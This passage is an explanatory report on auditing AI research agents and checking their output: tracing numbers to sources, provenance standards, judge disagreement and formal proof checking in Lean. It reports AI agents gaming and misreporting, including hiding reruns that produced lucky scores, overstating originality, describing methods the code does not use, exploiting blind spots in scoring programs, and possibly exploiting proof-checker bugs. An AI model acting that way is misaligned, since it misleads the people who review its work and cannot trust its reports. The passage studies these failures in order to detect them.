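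The tags also did not prevent one paper from badly misdescribing its method. On the cloud-copying problem, ScientistOne described its program as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model. The code is a fixed set of routing rules that never calls a language model. The writing model probably described the search that produced the program instead of the program itself, since language models had guided that search. The verifier compares method claims with the experiment log, which could easily contain such wording. Checking the claims against the final code would be a more direct test. DeepScientist made a similar mistake when it described a standalone load-balancing program as an evolutionary search over 27 generations.

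### How far to trust the comparison

The same team designed the standard, built ScientistOne to meet it and ran the audit. None of the rival systems was built for these problems, so the team had to adapt each one. This makes the ranking less certain, but it doesn't undermine the failures the team traced, since human reviewers confirmed every flagged score, rule violation and reference.

The AI Scientist was especially ill-suited to the task because it is built to train machine-learning models. Most of its first runs trained neural networks instead of solving the assigned problem. The team rewrote its instructions in more than a dozen places and added code for calling the scoring program to its starting file. In ten runs, the agent copied that pattern to tune its own solution, which the audit counted as breaking the rules.

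The AI Scientist's score for matching method to code has a further problem. The team changed how the system selects its final program but did not regenerate the papers, so in all 15 runs the audited program used a different algorithm from the one the writing model had seen. For these reasons, Meng and colleagues leave it out of comparisons on rule-breaking and method descriptions, but they keep its score check. Keeping that check is questionable, because a paper about one program may correctly report a score that another program cannot reproduce. The borrowed ablation score is stronger evidence than the total of five in 12. Among the other four systems, 26 of 60 papers still described a fundamentally different method from the one in the code.

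ScientistOne's clean record on rule-breaking also needs qualifying, because the audit left out a violation in one of its solutions. The task was to rearrange a table so that neighbouring rows begin with the same text, which lets a language model reuse earlier work. ScientistOne ordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows and then gave them all the original column names, so a price could end up under "city". The scoring program counted only rows and characters, so it did not detect the mislabelling. AI-Researcher and DeepScientist used the same trick. The audit counted a violation only if at least three of five model judges flagged it. AI-Researcher's case met that threshold, but DeepScientist's got two votes and ScientistOne's got one. The audit did not measure how many other violations it missed.

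### Accurate sentences, misleading reports

A claim verifier checks the sentences in a draft, so it cannot flag what the draft omits. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, the agents failed to report most or all of the reruns they had done to get lucky scores. Owen and Bye found that the agents also overstated their originality in both write-ups. They described their mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged earlier methods, even where their own reasoning showed that they had started from them. Claude Fable 5.1, tested later, presented a change that had contributed little to its score as its main novelty.

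Owen and Bye do not call these write-ups directly untrue. Even if every sentence about a mechanism had a valid tag pointing to the code, the report would still mislead readers about whether the mechanism worked and who thought of it first. They conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

Adding caveats does not solve the problem, because too many can obscure a paper's findings. In the shadow evaluations, the agents responded to criticism mainly by narrowing their claims, and the graders found the papers hard to follow. R&D World quotes David Africa's complaint that the prose was "dense and heavily hedged", often so much that it obscured what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen could not quickly separate the important findings from the noise.

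These cases suggest changes to the hand-off. In the cherry study, the writing model should receive the final code and a single results file from the chosen run, with earlier and ablation runs in a separate, clearly labelled file. A script can insert the numbers from the results file into the text, so that when the estimate changes from 4 to 3.6 days, the abstract changes too. The writing model should draft the method section from the code. A second model that has not seen the draft can then describe what the code does, and a person can compare that description with the method section.

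The report's required contents should come from the original specification, because a list that the agent makes from its own runs will omit anything it failed to do. The report should include facts that an agent has little reason to report unprompted, such as the number of runs, the ideas that failed, the existing method it started from, and how much of the improvement disappears when its new component is removed.

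A reader with time to check only part of a draft should start with the sentences that interpret the results. These were the least accurate kind in the Kosmos reports, and software that matches numbers to log lines does not test them. For each one, the reader can ask what observation would have shown it to be false and whether the data could have contained that observation. The mouse study's data could not have, because nobody had measured rates.

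## Tracing a finished report's numbers to their sources

Suppose a reader receives the finished cherry-tree report and the folder of files behind it. The abstract gives an effect of 3.6 days per degree. Searching the folder for "3.6" finds it in nine places, including the results for all cities, a trial run on Kyoto alone, a settings file and a line recording how many seconds a script took. The search doesn't show which of these the abstract's figure came from.

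A claim's provenance is its recorded origin. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, describes provenance as information about the things, processes and people behind a result, which others can use to judge how far to trust it.

### What a usable record holds

A usable record for one number has six parts:

| Part | In the cherry study | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `flowering.csv` and its hash | Did the data change after the run? |
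| Code version | The saved version of `fit.py` | Did the run include the bug fix? |
| Settings | March–April average, 30 cities | Which way of averaging was it? |
| Random seed | 17 | Should a rerun give exactly the same answer? |
| Run | Run 42, completed on 3 May | Was this the trial or the final analysis? |
| Output line | `days_per_degree` in `all_cities.json` | Which number in the file is it? |

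A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents. Almost any change to the file produces a different hash.

Records of how each file was made can settle some questions without a rerun. In *TRACEs*, Anderson, Lofstead and colleagues (2026) put eight samples of *E. coli* through the same seven-step analysis and found between 4 and 790 genetic variants per sample. Each output file carried a record of its inputs, software and commands. The records differed only in the sequencing data, so the team could rule out the software and the reference genome as causes of the difference in counts.

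The records could not show which feature of the data mattered. Anderson and colleagues mention the length and number of the DNA fragments and the share of duplicates. But the samples come from a study of bacteria evolving over 50,000 generations, so some may have had more mutations.

### The W3C PROV model

W3C's standard for such records, PROV, has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or chart. An activity is a process that uses entities and generates new ones. An agent is any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, so a PROV agent need not involve a language model.

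W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The chart's provenance record shows that one step calculated regional figures from a government dataset and a list of regions, and a later step drew the chart from those figures. Derek, who works for a chart company, was responsible for both steps. Betty can compare the chart with the regional figures, and those figures with the dataset, to find the step that introduced the error.

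*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to language models. It treats each call to a model as an activity, and the prompt and response as entities. The paper applies this to a system under development for 3D-printing metal parts, in which a model's decision about one layer influences the next. If a layer comes out badly, an engineer can trace the decision back to its prompt and sensor data, and forward to the later layers it affected.

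### Why a log of actions is not enough

The cherry agent's trace log might show that it opened `all_cities.json` and then wrote the abstract. The log would show the same two actions whether the abstract gave 3.6 days, the outdated 4, or a number that appears nowhere. Rasheed and colleagues argue that action logs and ordinary PROV records both show what a system ran, but not which evidence supports which claim.

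In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose giving every claim its own record that points to its evidence, much like the tags in ScientistOne. In their example, a draft reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The verdict "unsupported" stays in the claim's record, so a reviewer can later list such claims without reading thousands of log entries.

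Yin and colleagues also want the log to keep rejected candidates and human interventions, because negative results are otherwise lost. But their paper only proposes a design, which depends on agents producing these records as they work, and most reports come with ordinary files instead.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to trace numbers using ordinary files, working with the 135 papers from *Into the Unknown*. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had graded each paper four times, for 540 judgments.

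Papers failed 52% of the checks comparing the text with the code and 38% of those tracing numbers, but only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values. One typical paper reported 400 rounds of training when the log recorded 320.

They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors and not results. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable to the right result, 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and six did not appear as a result at all. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, existed in the files. The share is about four in five after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in those papers. Some examples:

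| In the paper | In the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's fidelity |
| An average error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

The obvious automatic test, searching the files for each reported number, accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. To see how easily a wrong number passes, the team also shifted reported values by seven units in the last decimal place, which turns 0.4583 into 0.4590. About 88% of these wrong values appeared somewhere in the files.

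Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers and seldom invent them. The 88% figure weakens that conclusion, because an invented number could match something in a large folder by chance, and the annotators would then have labelled it as coming from the wrong source. If invented numbers match as often as the shifted ones did, about 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers would have appeared in the files even if all 53 had been invented, and 47 is the number observed.

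The individual cases are better evidence. The baseline's fidelity is easy to copy by mistake, but the 1.57 seconds looks like a coincidence. Misattribution clearly happens, but the study can't show how common it is compared with invention.

### How the checker works

The team replaces a simple search with a program that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. The program uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

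1. It collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. With each one it keeps the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It indexes the numbers in result files, such as tables and logs. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in an agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
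3. It finds candidate matches, which are entries that round to the reported number. For percentages it also tries multiplying by 100, so an entry of 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
4. It scores each candidate by comparing the words around the reported number with the words in the entry's name, line and file path.
5. It repeats the search and scoring for ten decoys, which are nearby values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below in the last decimal place.

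The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* is the set attached to the entry, the score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, general descriptions that overlap with almost any sentence. Suppose the sentence about 3.6 days has eight relevant words and the entry for all cities has five, four of which are also in the sentence. Together they have nine different words, so the score is 4 / (√9 × √8), or 0.47.

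In one real paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry called `half_chain_entropy_bits` with the value 0.87487. It scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the reported number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for one of its methods. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a setting that scored only 0.11. The checker did not certify the number, and the annotators also judged that it came from the wrong source.

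The low threshold lets some errors through. Suppose the draft gives Kyoto's figure as the result for all cities. If the Kyoto entry has four words and shares only "days" and "degree" with the sentence, it still scores 2 / (√10 × √8), or 0.22. The checker would certify the number unless a decoy scored as high.

Such errors were uncommon in the test. The checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. That includes 27 of 29 in papers the team had set aside until the rules were final. The annotators were members of the team but did not see the checker's results. Two of them agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled.

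Scoring the context helped most in catching misattributed numbers, raising the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. The decoys didn't raise that share further, but they cut the share of deliberately wrong values that passed from 18.9% to 1.3%, so they should help catch invented numbers.

### What "not certified" means

The checker certified only about 23% of the results it examined. In the papers set aside for the final test, an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers were traceable. For a report with 100 numbers, those rates give roughly the following:

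| | Traceable | Not traceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Not certified | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Of the 77 uncertified numbers, 44 were supported, so a lack of certification does not mean that a number is false. But uncertified numbers were unsupported more often than certified ones (43% compared with about 9%), so they need to be checked by other means.

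The checker can miss a traceable number when a sentence reports several results at once, because only a few of the sentence's words match any one entry. It can also miss one when a file holds a grid of similar values with similar names, or when a vaguely named log line scores higher than the right entry. Agents can make their reports easier to check by giving results descriptive names and saving any value they calculate while writing.

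Certification rates also vary by agent. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents.

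That cannot be the whole explanation. If the checker certifies 76% of Astra's numbers and is right about 92% of those it certifies, it must be finding at least 70% of the traceable ones, about twice its usual rate. Astra's files are probably also easier for the checker to match. The 76% is based on only 113 numbers from four papers.

### A model verifier and a second judge

The team gave the same task to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, with the annotators' written guide and the three best candidate entries for each number. On 129 numbers not used for tuning, the model accepted 97% of the traceable ones and the checker accepted 54%. The model also accepted more unsupported numbers. Across all 211 labelled results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with seven for the checker.

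The published totals for the 129 numbers also show what happened when the two disagreed:

| Checker | Model | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies | Accepts | 52 | 51 |
| Certifies | Rejects | 5 | 0 |
| Does not certify | Accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Does not certify | Rejects | 22 | 3 |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. The second row supports a stricter rule, though it covers only five numbers. A reader could accept a number without further checks only if both methods accept it, and start the manual review with the numbers that both reject, since 19 of those 22 were unsupported in this sample.

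Verdicts on whole papers also depend on the judge. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity, using the official instructions and marking scheme. Opus passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two models gave the same verdict on 22 of the 30. Both ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third.

Each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so rerunning the official judge would not have revealed the disagreement. The second judge, also developed by Anthropic, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Nobody settled the disputed cases, so the study doesn't show which judge was closer to the truth. The 21 passes out of 135 in *Into the Unknown* are therefore one judge's count, and another judge might have passed many more.

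### Four measures of auditability

A reader who wants to know how easy a whole report is to check needs a different kind of measure. Rasheed and colleagues propose one in their Auditable Autonomous Research standard. They call an agent auditable if an independent reviewer can check its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, without rerunning experiments or piecing together the reasoning from logs. Their four measures might look like this for the cherry report:

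| Measure | Calculation | Cherry report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to their sources / all claims | 8 / 10 = 0.80 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim / all citations | 9 / 12 = 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts the report discloses / all conflicts among its sources | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| Audit effort | Minutes an expert spends on a sample / claims in the sample | 40 / 5 = 8 minutes |

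To test whether a citation is sound, software assigns a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim. The citation counts as sound if the score exceeds a threshold chosen for the field.

Coverage means little without soundness, because an agent could link every number to some run and score a perfect 1 for coverage even if half the links led to the wrong run. Contradiction transparency is the hardest to measure, since someone first has to find all the conflicts among the sources. Any conflict that nobody notices makes the report look more transparent than it is.

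Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with the single question of whether retrieval makes a model's long answers more accurate. In this example, an agent that hides its reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while one that records it scores 1 on all three. The example does not test how existing agents compare.

### Symposium's shared record

A trace can also break after the report is finished, when somebody corrects a file that other work relies on. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes a shared record in which nobody can alter an entry after publishing it. A research group's agents, and its people if they wish, publish their data, analyses and arguments there. To correct the cherry estimate from 4 days to 3.6, the agent would publish a new entry that names the old one and explains the change. Anyone who had relied on the 4 could still find the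 original entry and see why the estimate changed.

A citation in Symposium can point to one cell of a table or one sentence of a paper. Whoever publishes an entry must declare which parts of it may serve as evidence, and software can reject an argument that cites anything else as evidence. An agent's plans and messages stay in the record, but no later argument can use them as findings.

Arguments have the most structure. Each one contains a claim, its scope, the evidence, any assumptions, a verdict and the decision it is meant to inform. An author can also state what result would have counted against the claim. In Pratt's invented example, researchers find that four lung-cancer cell lines stop growing without a protein called MYC, and conclude that such cancers in general depend on it. The argument cites the measurements and the general conclusion separately, with a note that both come from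 the same study, so that readers won't mistake them for independent confirmation.

Symposium's software can check that links work and that authors have filled in the required fields. It does not check the quality of the reasoning, so an agent could fill every field with nonsense. Pratt leaves that assessment to community members. Working software is available, but trials with research groups are still to come, so it is unclear how well agents will use the fields.

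### What records cost

Basic records take up little space. In *ProvCards*, Auge, Holitschke and Klettke (2026) stored the full record of a two-step analysis of weather data in 6 kilobytes. They describe two ways to create such a record. A pipeline can write it while running, which requires extra code at each step. Alternatively, a program can reconstruct it later from the logs, but only if they contain the necessary information.

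Recording provenance in finer detail can take much longer. *ProvQML* (2026) describes a system that records provenance while fitting statistical models. In the slowest case, fitting took 273 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for another system that kept no such record. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the two systems.

Storing the files the records point to can be a bigger burden. In the bacteria study, the intermediate files for eight samples took up 67 gigabytes even in a compact format. Anderson and colleagues could not say how much record-keeping slowed the analysis, because they never ran the analysis without it. Large folders also make checking harder. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not run their checker on 33 of the 135 papers, mostly because the files exceeded their storage limit or took too long to process.

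Rasheed and colleagues answer the cost objection by arguing that poor records also create work. Independent evaluators of The AI Scientist spent hours reconstructing what it had done, which took almost as much effort as doing the research themselves. This is a good argument for keeping some record, but not for recording everything. Rasheed and colleagues also cite systems in which storing information as a graph of linked facts lowered costs or improved answers. Those graphs helped agents do their tasks, so the results are weak evidence that detailed records make audits cheaper.

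A reasonable compromise is to record the six basic parts for every run, and to trace individual rows of data only for the results that the main conclusion depends on. In the cherry study, that would mean listing the cities and years that went into the 3.6 and those the code dropped.

### What a perfect trace cannot show

A complete trace shows where a number came from, but the experiment behind it may still be unsound. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, finds that agents increasingly check easy things, such as whether an experiment finished and reported a result. They rarely check whether it had enough data to detect the effect, how many comparisons they tried, or whether something else could explain the result.

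A trace can help a person find some of these faults. If the code treated Fahrenheit readings as Celsius, a reader can follow the record to that line and may notice the mistake. But suppose the cities that warmed most also installed the most street lighting, and that lighting changes when cherry trees flower. The 3.6 days would then combine the effects of warming and lighting, even though every link from the abstract to run 42 was correct. A reader couldn't discover this from the folder if nobody had recorded the lighting. To separate the effects, the researcher would need lighting data for each city or, better, an experiment that kept trees at the same temperature with and without lamps.

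## Checking mathematics with a proof assistant

In mathematics, a complete record of the reasoning can be enough to show whether a result is right. A proof assistant is a program that checks such a record step by step. Most machine-checked results of 2026 use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013.

Mathematicians needed proof assistants before language models existed. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to make a computer check it. Language models have made hard-to-check proofs more common. According to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, the Leiden Declaration, which hundreds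 of mathematicians signed, warns that models write plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs.

### How the kernel works

A proof in Lean is a piece of code. One example is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. Given *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*, the proof has to supply a number that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself. It supplies *k* + *m*, along with the rules of algebra that turn (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) into (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every rule applies. If the proof supplied *k* + 2*m* instead, no valid rules would turn *a* + *b* into that number added to itself, and the kernel would reject the proof.

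The method used to find a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable. It has to express the result in the kernel's language, so only the kernel needs to be right, as ammkrn explains in an online guide to Lean. Suppose a model's attempts at a theorem are independent and only 1% of them are valid. After 459 attempts, it has a 99% chance of having found a proof, and the kernel will have rejected the failures. An unreliable model needs more computing time, but the proofs that pass are no less correct. Although picking one success out of hundreds of attempts would bias an experimental result, it does no harm here because a wrong proof cannot pass by luck.

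### From a question to a checked theorem

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informal statement | Someone writes the claim in ordinary mathematical language | The wording allows two readings |
| Formal statement | A person or model translates it into Lean | The code means something else |
| Proof search | A model proposes proofs | It finds none |
| Checking | The kernel accepts or rejects each one | The kernel has a bug |
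| Human explanation | A person or model writes a version for readers | The text describes a different argument |

Translation into Lean can come at different stages. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it finally translated them into Lean, according to a company statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

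Proof assistants catch the errors that referees used to spend most of their time on, which leaves the translation of mathematics into formal language as the weak point. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only the first. Slides from a DARPA mathematics programme, published by the Topos Institute (2026), list the problem of meaning first among four challenges for automatic translation.

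### A true theorem about the wrong numbers

A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself. The first is 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3, and the next is 28. An old question asks whether any perfect number is odd. Suppose a model translates the question into Lean and forgets the words "other than itself":

```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n, IsPerfect n ∧ Odd n :=
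  ⟨1, by simp [IsPerfect], odd_one⟩
```

The first line defines a perfect number as one that equals the sum of all its divisors. The theorem states that an odd perfect number exists, and the proof uses 1 as the example. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so the sum is 1 and the kernel accepts the proof. Every step is valid, but the theorem doesn't address the old question of whether an odd perfect number exists, because the standard definition leaves the number itself out of the sum.

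The same slip gives a quick "proof" that no odd number above 1 is perfect. Any number *n* above 1 has at least the divisors 1 and *n*, which add up to more than *n*, so no number above 1 meets the faulty definition. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous, meaning that it is true only because there is nothing it applies to.

A few known cases expose the mistake:

| *n* | Sum of all divisors | Sum without *n* itself | Perfect? |
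|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| 15 | 24 | 9 | No |
| 28 | 56 | 28 | Yes |

Under the faulty definition, 1 is perfect and 6 is not. Replacing `n.divisors` with `n.properDivisors`, which leaves out *n*, fixes both. Even then 0 would count as perfect, because Lean's library gives it an empty list of proper divisors. The library's own definition therefore also requires *n* to be greater than 0.

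A real theorem usually rests on many more definitions. In The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that the existing formal libraries have many gaps. When a definition is missing, the person or model writing the proof has to supply it, and readers must check it too.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is software, and in July 2026 it had a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The code contained no gaps and Lean accepted it, but it exploited a fault in the kernel that allowed any statement to be proved. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix within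 an hour of the formal report, three days after Kumar's publication.

A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof, which exploited a different bug in nanoda, according to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Using several independent checkers therefore protects well against accidents, but less well against a proof built to exploit bugs in all of them. Other proof assistants, such as Isabelle, have had bugs of this kind, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

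A proof written in good faith is unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs by chance. But a model that works to get proofs accepted might find such a bug, much as Claude Fable 5 found ways to exploit a scoring program. Lean's manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them more strictly with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement and no proof. Comparator then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, using the same definitions and only permitted axioms. It can also run several checkers. But if the challenge file contained the faulty definition of a perfect number, comparator would still approve the theorem about the number 1.

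### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems (The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

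About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The rest depended on ordinary reading, and OpenAI had warned that they could contain problems. On October 7 it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, which is why some accounts give the total as 719 instead of 722. It also revised 14 others to repair arguments or clarify conditions. OpenAI records each correction as a new version and keeps the old ones public, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

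A reader of the informal proofs needs to know both the number of attempts and how strict the review was. If a model wrote wrong proofs for 3,600 problems and its review step passed 1% of them, 36 wrong papers would enter the collection.

OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians and physicists who take no payment from AI companies. AGMAI drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community for its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It asks laboratories to formalise proofs as far as possible and supply a challenge file for comparator. If that would take too long, the laboratory should state how much of the proof it has formalised, for example everything except some standard results. It should also report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

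### The November proofs

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about the permanent of a matrix. The permanent of a two-by-two matrix is *ad* + *bc*, whereas its determinant is *ad* − *bc*. The determinant of a large matrix can be computed quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

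Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and its Lean version about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. The Lean version passed three independently written checkers (Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*). A reader checking the translation into Lean has to look closely at the definition of a circuit, the sequence of additions and multiplications that the theorem counts. If the definition allowed no negative numbers, the formal theorem would still be true, but computer scientists have known that version since the early 1980s. It leaves out the hard part of the problem, which is ruling out shortcuts in which terms cancel.

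OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, followed on November 24. The standard method takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. The new one takes about *n*√(log *n*), with a proof that no linear circuit, a method that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, can do better. Root.cz reports that the main claims have Lean versions. For a million measurements, the ratio between the two formulas is about 4.5, using logarithms to base 2. A program won't necessarily run 4.5 times faster, because the formulas ignore constant factors, which could be large. To know what Lean confirmed, a reader has to check the formal statement for conditions such as the ignored constants and the restriction to linear circuits.

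The companies mostly prepared material for others to check whether the formal statements matched the original problems. In OpenAI's August release, an index file listed twelve main results with their Lean names and axioms, so a mathematician could read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed" (noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). In its documentation for the VP ≠ VNP proof, Anthropic stated that no human mathematician had checked the proof and that Lean confirms only the statements in the formal files (NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*).

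In November, Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. In its documentation, the company leaves it to a human reader to confirm that the Lean statement is equivalent to the published conjecture, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). The accompanying article was not machine-checked either.

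Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, which makes an additional check possible. Each proof has its own Lean version, and the approaches differ in places, as RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* notes. If the two formal statements were written independently, a mathematician could try to prove in Lean that each implies the other. Success would make an accidental error in either statement much less likely, though both could still reflect the same misreading.

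### What to check in a formal proof

A reader who cannot follow the proof can still examine four things:

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Read the final theorem with all its conditions | It assumes something the paper claims to prove |
| Definitions | Follow each term back to its definition and try known cases | 6 is not perfect |
| Axioms | Run `#print axioms` with the theorem's name | Anything besides `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` |
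| Unproved gaps | Look for `sorryAx` in the same list | It appears |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The three in the table are standard, but anyone can add more, and Lean cannot check whether they are consistent. The Lean Language Reference shows how one false axiom leads to a proof that 2 = 5. The word `sorry` marks a step that the writer has left unproved. Lean's editor can show a theorem as complete even if an earlier result it uses contains a `sorry`, so the list of axioms is a more reliable way to tell whether the proof is complete.

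That list exposed a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the security company Trail of Bits built to demonstrate a fault (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The list contained a fourth entry with `native_decide` in its name, which means that the proof relied on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

Lean's list of axioms will not reveal every gap. If a writer makes an unproved result a condition of the theorem ("if this result holds, then..."), Lean will report no extra axiom. This can be a good way to use published work, and one of the theorems that accompany the Aaronson–Ambainis proof depends on a result that nobody had formalised. The reader still needs to know about such conditions, so the first check includes them.

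Models can help search for bad statements. The instructions for automated reviews in TauCetiProject, a Lean library, tell the model to look for wrong translations and vacuous theorems. A person still does the final reading, and de Moura told a Stanford symposium that he expects this to continue.

### Whether a proof nobody understands adds knowledge

On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read, and Lean's developers expressed "full confidence" in it a day later (Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

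There is a good case that this is knowledge. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and a checked proof is more reliable than a referee's word. Every published theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" now holds without the condition. Engineers can also program the new Fourier method without following the argument behind it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) makes the related point that Lean helps people collaborate by letting them build on work by strangers or by AI.

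Many mathematicians think this misses the purpose of the subject. Peter Scholze, quoted in *End of Civilization News*, wrote in support of the Leiden Declaration that the "goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics". Terence Tao argued in October that solving problems is only a means, and that blindly optimising for it is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". Someone who understands a proof can see which conditions matter and where else the method might work, and a list of 17 million checked steps gives little help with either.

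Understanding may come after a proof has been verified. Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which suggests that people can extract general ideas from them. At a Harvard summit in October, 32 mathematicians agreed that turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics is an important contribution in itself, and that formal proof should supplement existing practice (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). The start-up Axiom already submits readable proofs to journals with Lean versions, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). AGMAI wants the laboratories to help pay for this work without directing it.

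Both sides can accept that a checked theorem is true, and they disagree mainly about what a proof is for. But defenders of unread proofs tend to overlook that understanding a proof also helps people catch wrong definitions. Anyone who followed the one-line proof about odd perfect numbers would see at once that the definition was wrong. Nobody would notice that a 17-million-line proof was suspiciously easy, so people have to read its statement and definitions much more carefully.

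### Other fields

Lecture slides by seewoo5 list other uses of formal checking, including processors, flight control, cryptography, compilers and operating systems. People design these systems, so they can specify exactly what each one should do and prove that its design does it.

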